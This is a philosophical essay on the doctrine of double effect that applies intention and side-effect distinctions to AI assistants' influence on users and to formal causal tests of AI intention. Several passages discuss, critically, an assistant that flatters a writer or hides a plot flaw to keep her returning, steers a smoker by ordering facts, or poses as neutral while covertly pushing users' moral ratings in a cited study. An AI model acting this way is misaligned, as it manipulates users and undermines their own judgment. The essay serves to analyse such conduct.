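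Much of this dispute is about words, as Foot recognised. Supporters of the doctrine can accept Sidgwick's use of "intention" and restate their view in Bentham's terms, saying that one may sometimes bring about obliquely what one may not bring about directly. They can also agree with Sidgwick that the tactical bomber is responsible for the children's deaths, which is why he needs a proportionately serious reason for causing them. Sidgwick would still have to show that the same reason could justify the terror bomber, and that doesn't follow from both pilots being responsible.

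The British Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that Sidgwick's definition had done great damage. *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) summarises her charge that moral philosophy since Sidgwick had become consequentialist, judging acts by their results, partly because of a bad philosophy of intention. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she imagines a man with a duty to support a child. It would be wrong for him to stop paying because he was tired of it, or to put pressure on somebody. But suppose he must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, where he won't be able to support the child. Anscombe argues that, on Sidgwick's view, he is responsible for the child's loss in just the same way as if he had aimed at it. He can then only weigh that loss against how bad the disgraceful act would be, and he may talk himself into doing it.

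A follower of Sidgwick could reply that the man who goes to prison has a better reason than the man who is tired of paying. That is true, but it doesn't cover a man who stops paying to put pressure on someone for a good cause. The result might be just as good, but he would still have chosen the child's loss as his means.

Elizabeth Anscombe also criticized the doctrine's supporters. *War and Murder* (1961) ridicules the idea that people can choose their intentions by making a little speech to themselves about what they mean to be doing. On that theory, a servant could innocently hold the ladder for his burgling master so long as he told himself he was only trying to keep his job. *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect*, in the religious magazine First Things, quotes her view that it is "nonsense to pretend" that people don't intend the means they choose. In her account, a person's honest answers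 to the question "Why are you doing that?" reveal their intentions. A terror bomber asked why he is bombing the facility has to say that it will kill the children, and has to mention their deaths again to explain how he expects to win, while the tactical bomber can explain his whole plan without mentioning them.

*Intention, Character, and Double Effect* argues that the difference between the two pilots' plans matters morally because a person seeks an intended effect but only causes a side effect. That describes the difference well, but someone who cares only about the dead children will still ask why seeking their deaths is worse than knowingly causing them.

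### How narrowly can an agent describe the aim?

The "Why?" question works only if people must describe their means honestly and fully, and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett showed how hard it is to say what that involves. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) summarises his argument. The terror bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war is over. If they miraculously came back to life the day after the surrender, his plan would still have worked. So he appears to intend only their seeming deaths, with their real deaths a side effect.

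Bennett reached this result while looking for a precise test that would separate the two pilots. He settled on asking whether each would have been readier to call off his raid had he expected every civilian to survive it. For the test to work, each pilot has to adjust his beliefs about what would *follow* from there being no deaths, but not his beliefs about what would have to come before. The terror bomber then thinks that enemy morale would hold, so he calls off the raid. The tactical bomber still expects to destroy the facility, so he goes ahead. So far the test gives the answer that supporters of the doctrine want. But if the terror bomber expected the civilians to lie lifeless until the surrender and then recover, he too would go ahead, which means that by the same test he never intended their deaths.

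In Foot's version, some cave explorers are trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the entrance. If they blow him up with dynamite, could they say that they intend only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresee his death? Foot thinks this is ridiculous and that supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject it. They might say that his death is too *close* to the explosion to count as a separate effect, but she expects them to have considerable difficulty saying how close is too close. This is called the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged. The problem matters because a narrow enough idea of intention makes the doctrine "limitlessly permissive", as McMahan (1994) puts it in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

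Gilbert Harman suggested that people's intentions can't be finer than their thoughts. An ordinary terror bomber has never distinguished between his victims being dead and their seeming dead until the surrender, so he can't intend one without the other. This is plausible as psychology, but it has the strange ethical result that a bomber could improve his moral position by learning Bennett's distinction between the two.

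Anscombe had compared such borderline cases to twilight, which doesn't prevent us from telling day from night. But Bennett's example, a bomber who kills civilians to terrify a population, is the standard illustration of the doctrine. By the best test of intention Bennett could devise, the bomber doesn't intend to kill them.

### Quinn on using people

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to avoid the problem by asking whether the person intends to involve the victims in something that serves his purpose, and whether this involvement harms them, rather than whether he intends the harm itself. If so, he harms them through *direct agency*. His agency is *indirect* when he intends no such involvement, or when the involvement he intends doesn't contribute to their harm. The terror bomber may say that he intended only to make the children seem dead, but he still intended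 an explosion to reach them because that would serve his plan, and it killed them. The tactical bomber's agency is indirect because he didn't intend to involve the children in his plan.

This version also better explains why intention matters. Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because it involves an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. The children, or their parents, could make that complaint against the terror bomber but not against the tactical bomber. Quinn claims only that direct agency takes a greater benefit to justify, not that it is always wrong.

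Critics have found cases that the definition handles badly. In one from Fischer and colleagues, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library and would be embarrassed if Sam overheard. He makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse to get Sam to leave. Sam drives off and a drunk driver kills him. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something that served his purpose, and Sam died as a result, so this counts as harmful direct agency. But Jack is nothing like a terror bomber. Quinn could insist that the harm must come from the very aspect of Sam's involvement that was useful to Jack. Jack needed Sam out of the library, and being out of the library didn't kill him. But this brings back the problem of closeness, because the terror bomber could reply that he needed the children to seem dead, and seeming dead didn't kill them.

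One could also require that the person foresaw the harm, as in the traditional doctrine. That deals with Jack, who had no idea that Sam would die, but not with all of the objections. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, argues that people can do some plainly permissible things for the very reasons Quinn finds objectionable, and that Quinn's justification would make those acts wrong too.

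Another objection concerns surgery. A surgeon whose risky operation kills the patient has deliberately involved her in what harmed her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as permissible direct agency that double effect can't explain. I think this objection is weaker than it looks because, as Fischer and colleagues note, Quinn has in mind cases where the agent violates a victim's rights. A patient who has agreed to an operation for her own benefit can't complain that the surgeon treated her as available for his purposes.

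### Do intentions bear on the act or on the agent?

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon accept that the two pilots have different intentions, but deny that this affects whether either may drop the bombs. McMahan sets out their arguments and replies to them. Thomson imagines a pilot who asks in advance whether he may bomb the facility. She thinks it would be very odd to answer that it depends on what he would intend, and to tell him to look inward to find out. In her view, the reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world, such as how many children will die and what victory is worth.

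McMahan replies that a conscientious pilot usually forms his intention only after deciding what he may do, so he has no intention to examine while he is deciding. But the terror bomber already has a reason for the raid and can sensibly ask whether he may bomb the facility *for that reason*, and McMahan thinks he may not.

In Thomson's other example, Alfred wants his wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that surely he may give it to her. McMahan agrees that Alfred may give her the medicine, but not that he may give it to her in order to kill her. Even so, McMahan thinks an onlooker should encourage Alfred to go ahead, because morality demands much more of us about our own intentions than about other people's. For the same reason, a commander may send a pilot with a terror bomber's motives on a justified raid if no other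 competent pilot is available.

Scanlon adds that people can choose what to do but can't choose what to see as a reason, so a rule about permissible acts can't require them to act for a good reason. McMahan replies that people can deliberate about their reasons, and that we blame those who don't deliberate properly. For Scanlon, a bad intention shows what is wrong with how a person deliberated, but it doesn't make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

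Frances Kamm argues that if the tactical bomber may drop his bombs, the terror bomber's victims can't object to the same act from him, because a pilot's bad reason doesn't by itself give them a right that he refrain. McMahan answers that the same reasoning would permit acts that seem wrong. Suppose you may let a murderer kill a man because saving him would break several of your bones. It still seems wrong to shoot the man yourself a moment earlier to preserve his organs for transplants, although he would be no worse off. Philosophers like Kamm, who think that killing is worse than letting die, already accept that how a death comes about can matter even when the victim loses nothing by it. This removes one reason for denying that intention matters, though it doesn't prove that intention matters in the same way, since killing and letting die differ in what the agent does and not only in what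 he thinks.

Even if Thomson and Scanlon are right, intentions are useful for predicting what people will do when a plan goes wrong. As Foot notes, if the man on the track finds a foothold and survives, the tram driver won't jump off and attack him with a crowbar. But the judge's plan requires a death, so if his victim survives, he will have to find another way to kill him. Foot and Bennett object that this can't vindicate the doctrine, which is supposed to apply even when the deaths are certain. That objection is fair, but deaths are seldom certain outside philosophers' examples.

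### Kamm's third category

Kamm also thinks dividing effects into intended and merely foreseen is too simple. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she describes a host who wants to give a party so that everyone can have fun. The host foresees a terrible mess and wouldn't hold the party if it meant cleaning up alone, but expects the guests to feel indebted and help. The host gives the party *because* the guests will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. The party depends on this expected effect, so their feeling indebted is more than a side effect, but it is neither the host's goal nor a means to the fun.

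Kamm calls the resulting view the doctrine of triple effect. It sometimes allows a person to act partly because a harm will occur, even when it would be wrong to aim at that harm. She uses it to explain Thomson's variation on the trolley problem. A bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track with one person on it. The side track loops back towards the five, and only a collision with the one person will stop the trolley from coming round and killing them. Thomson thinks the bystander may divert it, since an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference. If so, the case seems to be a problem for the traditional doctrine, because the bystander needs the collision. Kamm argues that the bystander diverts the trolley to remove the threat from the front. This creates a new threat from behind, and the bystander acts because the collision will remove that threat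 too, but not in order to cause the collision.

McMahan doesn't share the intuition that the bystander in the loop case may divert the trolley. Suppose that after throwing the switch, the bystander finds that she could free the person on the side track. If she leaves him there because she needs his body to stop the trolley, she seems to be using him just as much as if she had pushed him in front of it. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the case, though Kamm could agree that leaving him there would be wrong, since the bystander would then be acting in order to have him hit.

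The party example holds even if the loop case doesn't, because people often count on an effect without trying to produce it. By Bennett's test, the host intends the guests to feel indebted, because the host would cancel the party if they wouldn't. But a host who intended this would also have a reason to strengthen the feeling if it seemed too weak, perhaps by hinting at how much the food cost, and Kamm's host need not do anything like that. If an assistant counted on influencing a user in this way, the influence would be chosen, because it helps explain why the assistant sent the reply, but it would not necessarily be intended.

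### The chairman and the environment

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that we can work out what someone intends before deciding whether he acted wrongly. Joshua Knobe's experiment in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003) casts doubt on this. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme *helps* the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

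Most people who read about the harm (82%) said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. The chairman foresees the effect and is indifferent to it in both stories, so the difference seems to come from whether the effect is good or bad. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with several thousand people for *Many Labs 2* (2018) and found a difference at least as large as Knobe's.

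The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is awkward for the doctrine. If someone diverts a trolley from a rare wildflower onto a track workman, many people would be inclined to say that he intended the workman's death. They would not be inclined to say the same of a bystander who diverts a trolley onto one person to save five. If people call a harm intended because they already think it was wrong to cause, intention can't explain why it was wrong. The familiar verdicts on the bombers might be circular in this way.

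Psychologists and philosophers have proposed other explanations of the result. Adams and Steadman (2004) suggest that people say "intentionally" in order to blame the chairman, since saying that he didn't do it intentionally would sound like an excuse. Edouard Machery (2008) thinks that people see the harm as a drawback that the chairman knowingly accepts in return for a benefit. He tested this with two stories about a customer who wants the largest smoothie in the shop. In one it costs an extra dollar, in the other it comes in a free commemorative cup, and the customer doesn't care either way. People were much more willing to say that he intentionally paid the dollar than that he intentionally got the cup, although paying a dollar isn't immoral. Richard Holton (2010) proposes that someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but that he follows a norm intentionally only if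 it guides him.

On any of these explanations, the experiment is good evidence against relying on snap judgements about whether someone did something intentionally. It is weaker evidence against the doctrine, which depends on what a person aims at. Knobe's participants could have said, without contradiction, that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but wasn't trying to harm it. We can also find out what he was aiming at without first deciding whether he was wrong. The test is whether he would still have started the programme if it had promised the same profits without affecting the environment, and by his own account he would have.

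## Which predicted effects on a user may an assistant accept as side effects?

We can sort the effects an assistant predicts into aims and side effects by asking whether it would give the same reply without them, just as we can ask whether Knobe's chairman would have gone ahead without the harm. Three replies that contain nothing false illustrate the test.

A man whose doctor has recommended an operation asks what could go wrong. The assistant tells him that 2 patients in 100 have a stroke, and predicts that he will be frightened and sleep badly. A woman who recently started writing fiction sends in a story, and the assistant tells her, correctly, that her dialogue is unusually good. It predicts that she will rely on it more and bring it drafts that she would otherwise have shown to her writing group. A smoker asks what cigarettes do to the body. The assistant starts with amputations and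 ends with how old his daughter would be if he died at sixty, because it predicts that putting the facts in this order will frighten him into stopping.

The doctrine of double effect gives different results for the three replies, depending on which of Mangan's conditions about the act, the intention, the means and the reason each reply meets.

The reply about the operation meets all of these conditions. Answering a medical question accurately is acceptable, and the assistant would have given the same answer to someone it expected to stay calm. The man's fear doesn't help him learn the number. He needs the number to decide whether to consent, and that is a good enough reason to tell him even if he loses a night's sleep.

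The praise is harder to judge, because the words are the same whatever the reason for them. If the assistant praised the dialogue because it was good and the writer had asked, then her reliance is a side effect, and perhaps no worse than relying on a good dictionary. It becomes a harm if she drifts away from her writing group or stops trusting her own judgment. One compliment is unlikely to do that, but a developer whose assistant praises thousands of people a day has to consider the combined effect.

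Suppose instead that training favoured praise because praised users come back. Then her reliance helps explain the assistant's praise, so the influence is chosen. The assistant may still not intend it, just as the host of Kamm's party does not intend the guests to feel indebted. But if the assistant also keeps quiet about a hole in her plot so that she will return tomorrow, the comparison with the party no longer holds, because the assistant is now trying to make her rely on it.

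The reply to the smoker fails the condition on means, because his fear is supposed to make him stop. This verdict is strange, because it puts an unpleasant half hour in the same class as the deaths the terror bomber needs, and on the strict doctrine no number of extra years of life could justify frightening him. Quinn's weaker claim, that harmful direct agency requires a greater benefit to justify it than harmful indirect agency does, fits the case better.

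The verdict also misses what many people would object to, which is being steered. Suppose the assistant had found an order of facts that made the smoker cheerful, and he stopped smoking because of his good mood. The doctrine is about causing harm, and here there would be no bad effect to examine. The smoker could still complain that the assistant had decided what he ought to do and then looked for the words that would make him do it.

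### In saying and by saying

Intending to influence someone can't be wrong in itself. In the reply about the operation, the assistant aims to change what the man believes, and without that aim it would have no reason to answer him.

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin separates illocutionary acts, which are what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as informing, warning or promising, from perlocutionary acts, which are what the speaker brings about *by* saying it, such as convincing, alarming or deterring. The distinction has "something like canonical status", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012). When the assistant tells the man about the strokes, warning him is an illocutionary act and alarming him is a perlocutionary one.

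A warning needs what Austin calls uptake, which means that the man has to understand the words and take them as a warning. Otherwise the assistant has only tried to warn him. Uptake is an effect on the listener that is part of informing him, so a speaker who means to inform necessarily aims at it. Fear is different, because the man has been warned even if he isn't afraid. Austin also separates the object of a speech act from its sequel, with the example "I tried to warn him but only succeeded in alarming him". That is close to the difference between an intended effect and a side effect, although a sequel may be unforeseen.

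The distinction doesn't settle the smoker's case. Austin points out that one person may deter another simply by informing him of the consequences, "perhaps guilelessly yet opportunely", and that plain information almost always affects what people do. He says a judge who heard what was said could decide which illocutionary acts the speaker had performed, but not which perlocutionary acts had succeeded. Someone who read the smoker's chat would see that the assistant informed and warned him, and would see the same if the facts had been in alphabetical order. Perlocutionary acts aren't wrong in general either, since persuading is one of them. Austin's account does establish at least that an assistant with good reason to tell a user something needs no further excuse for aiming to be understood.

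### Aiming at understanding and aiming at a verdict

A narrower distinction is more useful. An assistant aims at a user's *understanding* if it wants her to grasp the facts, how they bear on her choice, and how certain they are. It aims at her *verdict* if it wants her to reach a particular conclusion. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas drew a related contrast between consent-oriented and success-oriented action. In *Understanding as an Aim and Aims of Understanding*, Baurmann describes the success-oriented agent as one who picks whatever means seem suitable and treats other foreseeable consequences as possible constraints on success. One difficulty with Habermas's contrast is that trying to be understood is also trying to succeed at something, so it helps to ask what would count as success.

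The test is whether the assistant would count the reply a success if the user understood it and decided otherwise. The reply about the operation passes if the assistant would be equally satisfied whether the man, knowing the risk, went ahead or declined. The reply to the smoker fails because the assistant ordered the facts to make him stop, so the reply would not have achieved its purpose if he understood them all and kept smoking. The praise passes if the assistant would have counted it a success had the writer learned that her dialogue was good and taken her next draft to her group.

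*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) contains an unusually clear failure. In the experiment, a chatbot discussed an immoral act with people who had rated it from 1 to 9. The researchers instructed the chatbot to present itself as a neutral dialogue coach while pushing ratings below 5 up and ratings above 5 down, without stating the direction. They also told it that the main goal was to make the rating "more justified and more reflective". But nothing about the act itself could explain the direction of the push, since two people who rated the same act 4 and 6 would have been pushed in opposite directions, and the direction was random for someone who began at 5. A participant who thought hard about every consideration and kept the same rating would have counted as a failure under these instructions.

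American courts have considered a real case like the smoker's. In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered tobacco companies to print pictures on cigarette packets, including a crying woman and a man smoking through a hole in his throat. The agency said the warnings would discourage people from starting and encourage smokers to consider quitting. The D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court, struck the rule down. It accepted that the government may campaign against smoking, but thought these pictures went beyond informing people and tried to "browbeat consumers into quitting". The FDA had cited research finding that worry and disgust predict how well consumers will understand a warning. If that is right, an assistant could frighten a user as a means of helping them understand, and its reply might pass the test but fail the doctrine's condition on means.

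The full D.C. Circuit overruled that decision in 2014. When the FDA tried again in 2020, it justified eleven new warnings by the government's interest in "greater public understanding" of what smoking does. The Fifth Circuit's *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration* (2024) upheld them against the companies' free-speech challenge as factual and uncontroversial, drawing on an earlier ruling that a fact remains a fact even if it provokes emotion. That is right, but it doesn't explain why a speaker picked the most upsetting facts. The judges were also deciding what the government may force companies to print, so their rulings can't settle what an assistant may say to someone who has asked it a question. The warnings are now on hold for an unrelated reason, and American packets currently need no pictures. The Fifth Circuit (2026) objected that the agency had required eleven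 warnings when Congress had prescribed nine, as Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) explains.

The test may seem to ask for too much indifference. A good doctor hopes that her patient will stop smoking, and is sorry when he doesn't. She can still think that she explained the risks well. The trouble is that a hope which does little in a doctor could do a great deal in a system that compares many drafts. Let $S(u, v)$ be the score that the system gives to a reply when it expects the user to reach understanding $u$ and verdict $v$. The reply about the smoker's health passes the test only if

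$$S(\text{understands}, \text{stops}) = S(\text{understands}, \text{carries on}).$$

If the left side is even slightly larger and a hundred drafts would inform him equally well, the system will send the one most likely to make him stop. A mild preference about his verdict would then decide everything about the reply that the facts don't settle.

### Where the test goes wrong

A user tells an assistant that he is thinking of killing himself and asks for help thinking it over. If he understood the reply perfectly and then killed himself, the reply would not have succeeded. The assistant should care what he decides, and should try to keep him alive and put him in touch with someone who can help.

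In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, the philosopher George Tsai describes a common justification for intervening, which is stronger the more impaired the person's deliberation is. The usual examples of impairment are intoxication, ignorance and serious psychological disorder. One also has to compare the harm of interfering with the harm of leaving the person alone. Both considerations favor intervening here, since the man may be in a crisis that will pass and his death would be irreversible.

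This exception needs limits, because an assistant could find some impairment in nearly anyone whose decision it disliked. The smoker is addicted to nicotine, and the planning officer dreads Mondays and may not be thinking clearly about money. It would be reasonable to require a grave harm and some sign of impairment besides the decision itself, so even a bad choice by the smoker or the planning officer would not be enough.

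The test also gives the wrong answer when the user has already made a decision and wants help sticking to it. If the smoker writes that he has decided to quit and asks the assistant to scare him, the assistant is still using the frightening order to influence what he does next, but it is supporting a decision he made himself.

Open argument is another exception. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) treats trying to change someone's mind on a moral matter by offering reasons as an essential way of recognising them as a rational agent. A friend who argues all evening that you should report a crime would be disappointed if you understood every word and did nothing, but hasn't wronged you, because you know what the friend wants and can answer back. The smoker doesn't know that the assistant arranged the facts to make him stop. A reply that fails the test therefore needs a justification beyond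 its being true, and openness about the aim can be a large part of one. Failing the test doesn't prove that the reply is manipulative (some accounts of manipulation don't require any aim at all).

A reply can also pass the test and still be objectionable. Suppose the smoker had asked only for a café with outdoor tables, and the assistant explained lung disease to him first, wanting him to understand it but not minding whether he smoked. Tsai has argued that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their ability to weigh the evidence themselves, and that it can be insulting and intrusive. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees that such persuasion can be wrong, but argues that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. That seems to explain the café case better, since the smoker didn't want this conversation and would have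 reason to be annoyed even if the assistant thought highly of his judgement.

### Reducing the harms one foresees

An assistant can also pass the test while being needlessly brutal. It might tell the man about his operation in words that will terrify him, when kinder words would inform him just as well. Proportionality alone would permit this, because his need to know about the risk probably outweighs a week of terror.

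Walzer's account of war adds the requirement that soldiers intend *not* to harm civilians, which takes action. As Luban (2011) explains it in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, merely not intending to harm civilians is too easy a standard, because soldiers could meet it by narrowing their intentions while acting exactly as they had planned. Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a First World War soldier whose task was to throw grenades into French cellars in case German soldiers were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although Germans in the cellar might have come out shooting. Walzer thinks he did no more than we should expect of a soldier.

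For an assistant, due care means looking for a milder reply before sending a harsh one. If two replies are equally informative and the assistant predicts that one will do less harm, it needs a reason to send the other. Writing in its reasoning that it only intends to inform is not such a reason, because this doesn't reduce the harm, just as a soldier attacking a cellar doesn't make the family inside safer by intending to kill only Germans.

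Luban also notices that people describe the same choice in war as brave soldiers taking on risk or cowardly soldiers passing it to civilians, depending on how much risk they already think soldiers should bear. There is less room for this dispute with an assistant, because it doesn't risk its life by revising a response. The developer has to test how people react, and users may have to wait longer or read more. These burdens can be real, but they are small compared with the risk Richards took.

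The harm can go beyond fear. Suppose the man also asks about the tablets he will take after the operation, which give some patients headaches. Telling him this may give him a headache. Researchers call this a nocebo effect, a bad effect caused by expecting it. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* estimates that between 40% and 100% of drug side effects arise this way, a range so wide that it is hard to use. According to *Minimizing Drug Adverse Events by Informing About the Nocebo Effect*, the evidence that disclosing side effects makes patients report more of them is mixed. But the same paper notes that patients who receive a placebo in drug trials tend to report many of the same side effects as those who receive the drug, which is hard to explain unless expectation has some effect.

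An assistant that knows this literature can foresee that a true warning might cause the symptom it describes. It could instead tell the man how many patients don't get headaches. As with Sunstein and Thaler's surgeon, this gentler wording can also change what he decides, even though it seems equally informative. Giving the numbers both for patients who get headaches and for those who don't avoids most of this problem. The assistant could also mention the treatment's benefits along with its possible side effects. *Avoidance of nocebo effects by coincident naming of treatment benefits* offers evidence for this from measurements of muscle strength.

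The assistant could also let him choose how much to hear. *The Nocebo Effect* discusses a proposal by Miller and Colloca in which a clinician explains the nocebo effect and offers not to list a treatment's mild, passing side effects. A clinician must disclose serious risks whatever the patient prefers, so the man could decline to hear about the headaches but not about the risk of stroke.

Due care would also change the other two replies. The assistant could tell the writer what makes her dialogue work, so that she can recognise it herself next time, and suggest that she read the scene aloud to her group. It could give the smoker the same facts in order of how common each disease is. There are good reasons to be harsher with him, for example if he has already misread a gentle version or asked for bluntness. Expecting harshness to make him stop is also a reason, but it is a reason for wanting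 him to reach a particular verdict, so it needs the kind of defence that applies to the man in crisis or the smoker who asked to be scared.

### Does the user's own decision break the chain?

Users don't decide all the effects an assistant has on them. The man didn't decide to be frightened, and nobody decides to have a nocebo headache. A developer might answer that none of this matters much because the user decides, but that answer could apply only to choices such as whether the man cancels the operation or the smoker throws away his cigarettes.

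English criminal law has a doctrine for this, *novus actus interveniens*, or a new intervening act. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a "free, deliberate, and informed" act by a second person normally relieves the first of responsibility for what follows. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on their view when it held that a man who supplied a drug had not caused another man to inject it. The article *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) calls it odd that the court's model of free agency was an addict craving his next dose.

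The article shows that courts don't apply the formula consistently. In *Blaue*, the victim of an attack made a carefully considered decision to refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and the attacker was still responsible for the death. The article prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's principle that the more expectable a person's reaction is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. A reaction is expectable if it is the sort of thing people do, or if whoever prompted it had special information about how this individual would behave. A strong push also connects whoever gave it more closely to the result than a slight one does, unless they knowingly exploited a weakness that made a slight push enough.

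The better an assistant's model of a user, the more of that user's reactions it can predict, including ones that would be unexpected from most people. The developer then can't excuse an effect by saying that the user's reaction was unusual. If the assistant knows that a smoker can't bear to think of his daughter without him, it doesn't matter that only an unusually devoted father would have responded as he did.

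The article also argues that an intended outcome is easier to attribute to the first person. In *Field*, a man won an older man's affection, became a beneficiary of his will, secretly drugged him to make him doubt his sanity, and finally urged whisky on him, hoping it would kill him, which it did. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction even though the victim knew he was drinking whisky, reasoning that he wasn't fully informed because he didn't know why his friend was pouring it. The article doubts this reasoning and relies instead on the long campaign and the purpose behind it. On either view, the man's concealed aim counted against him. Criminal cases are only a loose guide to advice. The article's reason for extending responsibility to intended outcomes applies only when bringing about the outcome is a crime, so it doesn't cover helping someone to stop smoking.

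Researchers who study assistants already treat an assistant as a cause of what happened even when the user made the decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, used a classifier to find users who regretted something they had done because of an AI. It counted a user who wrote "You convinced me to have that conversation and I wish I hadn't" as showing a causal link, although having the conversation was the user's own act. It did not count users who regretted a decision without mentioning the AI. This rule will miss people who never noticed what had influenced them, which is a serious gap if the concern is influence that users can't see.

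Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, argues in *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* that predicting your decision doesn't take it away from you, even if the prediction comes from a perfect simulation of you. He compares this to a compiler, which turns source code into machine code. The machine code may look nothing like the source and may run far faster, but the meaning of the source code still determines what the machine code does. Nesov also imagines a superintelligence that shows you a formal proof of what you are about to do. You can ignore the proof and do something else, in which case it was never correct. The proof could be the reason for your action only if you were someone who defers to such proofs.

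Several commenters thought this missed the danger, because a manipulator doesn't need to show you the proof. One wrote that if you can predict how an outcome depends on the inputs, and can choose those inputs, you can work backwards from the outcome you want and bring it about, within the limits of what the inputs can do. The commenter gave the example of boiling water in a kettle without being able to direct each exchange of heat inside it. Another conceded that the immediate cause of the action would remain inside the person, but said this is not what people want from free will.

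Nesov replied that strong manipulation destroys the person who was supposed to be deciding, so the result isn't that person's decision. Knowing what someone would decide requires considering how they would respond to many different inputs, and a single contrived input reveals little about that. This reply protects the original claim, but partly by definition, since a decision that someone else fully controlled no longer counts as yours. A commenter asked what disappears when this happens, and whether it would come back if the AI vanished. Nesov didn't settle this in his answers, and conceded that the argument was missing a prerequisite.

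No current assistant steers people as reliably as a stove boils water, and for ordinary advice both sides can be right. Suppose more users like the planning officer resign when the assistant mentions Mondays first than when it mentions savings first. Each user still makes her own decision, but a developer who knew of the difference would have to explain why the assistant started with Mondays. Nesov's point about other inputs also helps distinguish a steered decision from an advised one. If the planning officer would change her mind on learning that her savings would last only five months, the reply has left her able to weigh new facts. If the assistant had chosen its words so that no later fact would change her mind, it would be a much weaker defence to say that she signed the resignation letter herself.

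## How could one tell whether an AI system intends an effect or only foresees it?

One test is to suppose that the effect will happen whatever the system does, and ask whether the system would still choose the same action. If it would act differently, the effect was at least part of its reason for acting. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still have set the fire if her car was going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer was going to pay him anyway. He therefore intended to get the money and only foresaw the damage to the car.

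Bennett similarly asked whether each of the two bomber pilots would call off his raid if it would cause no deaths. His test removes the effect, whereas this one supplies it without the system having to act. With a machine, one may be able to run the test instead of imagining it.

### Three systems that advise the planning officer

Researchers use causal models to define what it means to hold an effect fixed. A causal model is a set of variables, with equations that calculate each one from the variables that influence it. For the planning officer, the variables could be which reply the assistant sends, how good its advice is, whether she resigns, and background facts like how close she already was to leaving. Researchers fix an effect by replacing its equation with a set value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Her resignation then no longer depends on the reply, but the quality of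 the advice still does.

The test also needs a utility function, which scores each way things could turn out, and it assumes that the system picks the reply with the highest expected score. Suppose replies A (savings), B (question) and C (Mondays) have quality 9, 8 and 7, and her chance of resigning after them is 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 respectively. Three systems make these predictions but score the replies differently. In the table, fixing the effect means giving all three replies the same chance of resigning as the reply the system originally picked.

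| What the system scores | A | B | C | Pick | Scores with the effect fixed (A, B, C) | New pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 9 | 8 | 7 | A | 9, 8, 7 | A |
| Quality + 10 × chance of resigning | 12 | 12.5 | 13 | C | 15, 14, 13 | A |
| Quality + 10 × chance of staying | 16 | 13.5 | 11 | A | 16, 15, 14 | A |

The system that scores quality alone sends A whether or not its choice of reply affects her chance of resigning, so it only foresees that she might resign. The system that rewards resignation sends C, but switches to A when her chance of resigning is 0.6 regardless of the reply. It was sending C, the worst of the three replies, to make her more likely to resign, so it intended that effect.

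The test gives the wrong result for the system that rewards staying. Its designer wrote the aim of keeping her in her job into its score, but it sends reply A with or without the fix, just like the system whose score doesn't depend on what she does. Reply A gives the best advice and is also the most likely to keep her in her job, and either advantage alone would be enough for the system to select it.

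### Fixing more than one outcome

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) illustrates this problem with a murder story. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If Louis wants only Rufus dead, the simple test gives the right answer. But suppose he wants both of them dead, and would plant the bomb to kill either one alone. Then he would still plant it if either of them were certain to die anyway, so the simple test implies that he intended neither death.

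Their solution is to fix outcomes as a set. An agent that performs action $a$ intends to affect an outcome if the outcome belongs to some set $O'$ for which

$$EU(a) \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a' \text{ with } O' \text{ fixed as it would be under } a),$$

and no smaller set contained in $O'$ has this property. Here $EU$ is expected utility, and $REF(a)$, the reference set, contains the other actions with which one compares $a$. In words, once the agent gets everything in $O'$ for free, some other action is at least as good.

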